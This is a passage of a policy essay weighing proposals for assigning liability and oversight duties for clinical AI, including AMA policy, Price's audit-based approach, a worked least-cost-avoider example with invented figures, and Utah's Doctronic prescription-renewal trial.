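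Provider groups have an interest in the outcome because their members usually pay when something goes wrong. The companies have the opposite interest. According to Bettelheim, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluation and to avoid monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. If the FDA gave each side what it wanted, hospitals would leave monitoring to the companies, which might do little more of it than they do today.

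The FDA also couldn't apply the providers' proposal to every tool their members use, because many note-taking tools and general chatbots are not medical devices. Lawyers have no equivalent agency to petition. A rule that made the model developer responsible for everything would be convenient for the retailer but hard to justify, because the developer has never seen the returns policy.

### A split by role

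The AMA published a liability framework for clinical AI on 29 October 2026, building on its recent guidance about how organisations should govern the technology (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives physicians, developers and deploying organisations distinct responsibilities. Its central argument is that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also criticises indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

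Two weeks later the AMA adopted a policy that goes further. Bettelheim reports that it calls for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or technology vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful error the product caused.

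The AMA's general principle, as Tanner describes it, is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. One of the AMA's examples shows why this appeals to doctors. An AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what information it used. A malpractice claim against that doctor would do little to prevent similar errors.

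Compulsory insurance is perhaps the most practical part of the policy. An injured patient could collect from the insurer even if the company went bankrupt, and the insurer might ask for test results before setting a price.

The words "as intended" could let the vendor control a doctor's protection through its instructions, though. If the instructions tell doctors to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error has arguably not used the product as intended and loses the protection. If they don't mention verification, a doctor who approves notes without reading them might keep it. Legislators could avoid this by asking what a reasonable doctor could have checked with the time and information available. That is close to the existing standard of care, so the protection would mainly help with errors that no reasonable doctor could have caught, where the AMA's argument is most convincing.

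The AMA, which represents doctors, has sought to limit their liability for AI since at least 2023, when it published principles to that end. It also wants doctors to keep their authority. In a 2025 statement on federal AI policy, it called clinical experts "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid for a given use. In November 2026, it distinguished AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine, which it reserves for doctors.

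These positions can be consistent. Doctors who help evaluate a tool over several months can reasonably claim expertise that one doctor with two minutes to review a single output does not have. But if the AMA considers a doctor's judgement too valuable for software to replace, it should accept that doctors must answer for failing to use that judgement in an individual case when they had the means.

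The American Bar Association's guidance already divides part of the responsibility by role, since it covers managers as well as the lawyer who files. The division still lacks a duty for the vendor of the research tool.

### AI that is safe without a doctor checking every case

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, he argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate AI, and he expects automation bias to persist even as medical schools teach more about the technology. Smaller hospitals that lack the staff to test AI locally end up relying on their clinicians anyway.

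In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, supported by training and continuing monitoring. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work where medical expertise is scarce. The FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI would adopt tests of how a product performs with minimal clinician oversight. After release, experts would audit random samples of its work.

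This proposal would help patients at rural clinics that have no specialist, whom the other proposals tend to leave out. A tool that is safe only when a specialist watches it is of little use to them. Testing the AI by itself also prevents a developer from relying on doctors to catch its product's errors, when nobody has measured how many they catch.

The most serious objection is that patients will bring problems that no test included, and with no clinician reviewing each case, nobody may notice until someone is hurt. A reasonable reply in defense of Price's approach is that routine review also misses errors, and an expert who audits a random sample can spend an hour on a case that a busy doctor would have approved in a minute. Auditing a sample also gives an error rate, which signing off on every case does not. This reply is fairly strong for a narrow task that many patients need, such as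 renewing a common prescription, but much weaker for a general agent that does something different each time.

Price has less obviously at stake than the others, though companies that hope to sell medical software without paying a doctor to watch it would welcome his approach. Organised medicine has moved some way towards that approach. In *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, Bruce (2026) reports that the AMA published a framework for AI agents in October, under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much evidence is enough and who judges it.

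### Giving the duty to whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

The AMA's principle resembles an older idea from law and economics, usually associated with the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents, without a court having to work out the details.

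Under the test, the product maker should clearly have the duty to warn of the hospital chatbot's silent fallback, because it can show a message on the screen at almost no cost. The hospital would have to infer the change from the chatbot's answers, and the doctor would probably never notice it.

The test is less helpful when several parties must all take care. Consider a tool that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans, with numbers invented for illustration. A hospital runs N scans through the tool, and a share p of them show a bleed. The tool misses a share m of the bleeds, and radiologists catch a share c of those it missed. If radiologists never dismiss a correct warning, then:

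Missed cases = N × p × m × (1 − c)

With 10,000 scans and p at 1%, there are 100 bleeds. If m is 10%, the tool misses ten of them. A catch rate of 90% leaves one missed bleed, and a rate of 40%, close to what the British breast-screening readers managed, leaves six. If the tool does worse on this hospital's scanners and m is 20%, a 40% catch rate leaves 12 missed bleeds, which is the starting figure for the table.

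| Change | Who can make it | Missed bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 12 |
| The tool's miss rate falls from 20% to 10% | The developer, if it learns of the problem | 6 |
| The catch rate rises from 40% to 90% | The hospital, by allowing more time, and the radiologists, by using it well | 2 |
| Both improvements | All three | 1 |
| The hospital switches the tool off | The hospital | 8, if radiologists alone would miss 8% |

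The hospital also controls N, because it decides which scans go through the tool. If it used the tool for only half the scans, it would miss six bleeds in that half and four in the other, or ten in total. Nobody in the chain has much control over how many patients have a bleed. Doctors who order fewer needless scans reduce N but raise p, so the number of bleeds stays the same.

Suppose the developer could prevent six missed bleeds by spending $300,000 on an improvement, or $50,000 each, and the hospital could prevent ten by spending $200,000 on extra reading time, or $20,000 each. The hospital can prevent them at a lower cost, so under the test, it has the duty. But two bleeds would still be missed. The developer's improvement would catch one of them, but without a duty the developer has no reason to make it. Whether catching that bleed is worth $300,000 depends on the value of avoiding a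 possible death or disability, and many people would say it is.

The answer changes again if 50 similar hospitals have the same scanners. One improvement by the developer would then prevent 300 missed bleeds at a cost of $1,000 each, so the developer could prevent them far more cheaply than anyone else. Nobody can know this, and the developer can't correct the fault, until hospitals test the tool and report what they find. Those tests prevent no missed bleeds if the developer ignores the results.

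The parties also differ in what they can detect. A radiologist who reads 1,000 of these scans in a year will see about ten bleeds. The tool will miss two, and at a 40% catch rate the radiologist will notice about one of those, which is too few to reveal a problem. The hospital as a whole has 100 bleeds, enough to tell a 20% miss rate from a 10% one fairly reliably, provided it follows up patients to find the bleeds that everyone missed. A small hospital with 500 scans has about five bleeds, and even at a 20% miss rate there is a one-in-three chance that the tool finds all five. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, and the developer or a regulator is better placed to organise that.

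Under Price's long-term plan, the tool would have to be safe with no routine reviewer, so c would be zero. To leave only one missed bleed in this example, the tool could miss no more than 1% of bleeds, a tenth of the 10% miss rate the developer started with. Lummis's approach instead depends on a high c, which the professional can't achieve without enough time and information. A sensible legal rule for such cases would give each party its own minimum duty and hold it responsible for that duty even if another party could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

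### Utah's trial of Doctronic

Utah is testing some of these ideas on real patients. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for the company Doctronic, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The signed terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and any change in the patient's condition. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise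 it must pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, but the approved list is broad and includes blood thinners such as apixaban as well as vitamins.

Human review decreases over three phases. Licensed doctors check the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state says the company must also show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

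Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring the system and must send the state monthly reports on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agreed with the AI. Patients must be told that they are dealing with AI and can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to a doctor. Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time.

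Under the liability terms, patients keep every legal remedy against Doctronic. But the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided that the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This protection is narrower than what the AMA wants because it does not cover lawsuits. Doctronic's malpractice insurance should help an injured patient collect damages, up to the policy limit.

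The agreement ran for 12 months from late October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. On 27 October 2026, Tanner still described the trial as under way, which suggests that the state granted the extension.

Early results are encouraging but limited. About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic analyzed the cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians had disagreed and rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit to patients.

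In October, the state released figures showing that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI in 91% of cases at first and 97% after a second review, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). As Yesil notes, agreement does not prove safety, because the doctors and the AI might both miss something that a proper appointment would have revealed. Automation bias could also have raised the figures if the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. But some of the disagreements may have arisen because the AI was too cautious.

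Doctronic's best-known statistic is even less relevant. The company says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). According to the agreement, this figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on the same drug for another three months.

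On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* calls it the first programme in the country to authorise autonomous AI renewals. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing said doctors were still reviewing every renewal before it went out and reminded the board that its role was advisory. It also invited members to examine the trial's data.

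That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the third. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in one renewal per 1,000, again an invented figure. If each of the first 250 patients has one renewal, there is a 78% chance that the doctors will see no serious errors. If the system later handles 10,000 renewals a month, it will make about ten serious errors a month. A random 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample a 65% chance. The state would do better to pick some cases at random and add more from the groups at highest risk, such as patients on blood thinners.

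Some dangers don't depend on how many cases the doctors review. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) objected that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in May whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the trial. It weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair comparison, since many human renewals also happen without an appointment. But a recent blood pressure reading would be a simple safeguard, and the pharmacist or the patient could supply it.

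Lummis's approach fits the first phase, in which a doctor approves each renewal. It offers little guidance for the third, in which most patients will have no doctor as a final check. The provider groups' approach fits better, because Doctronic both builds the tool and runs the service, so it can't blame a hospital for deploying it badly. The AMA would approve of the insurance, though its members may be less comfortable with doctors putting their names on prescriptions they haven't reviewed.

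The trial comes closest to Price's plan, since human review decreases as evidence accumulates. But Price wants experts to audit these systems, and Doctronic's monitoring depends heavily on its own doctors and reports. The company also gains financially if the state moves it to the next phase. Utah, which says it has no financial interest in the result, could strengthen the trial by choosing the samples itself and paying independent doctors to review them. Independent review will matter more as the programme grows. Yesil reports that other companies are moving into renewals for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne, and a first prescription, unlike a renewal, doesn't rest on an earlier decision by a doctor.

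### Where each proposal puts the duties

Utah's agreement assigns each of the main duties, including stopping the AI, which either the state or the company can do. The national proposals focus on testing, review and liability. In the table, "implied" marks an entry that follows from a proposal's logic. "Nobody in particular" means existing law or a contract would have to assign the duty.

| Duty | Professional as final check (Lummis) | Developer knows the system (provider groups) | Split by role (AMA) | AI tested to work without constant review (Price) |
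|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | The developer discloses known limitations, with no set tests | Developer | Developer, which also discloses performance data | Developer, including tests with minimal clinician oversight |
| Local testing | Nobody in particular | Developer, with the hospital's data (implied) | Deploying organisation (implied) | Hospital for now, with less need for it later (implied) |
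| Case review | Professional | Professional, without responsibility for the tool's hidden faults (implied) | Professional, for what they can control | Clinician in a limited role for now, experts checking samples later |
| Monitoring | Nobody in particular | Developer or vendor | Developer and deploying organisation (implied) | Hospital for now, experts auditing random samples later |
| Reporting | The developer updates its public documents | Developer (implied) | Each party reports the problems it finds (implied) | Expert auditors (implied) |
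| Stopping | The professional can reject an output, but nobody in particular must stop the tool for everyone | Developer (implied) | Deploying organisation for its own staff, developer for all customers (implied) | Regulator or deploying organisation, after a failed audit (implied) |
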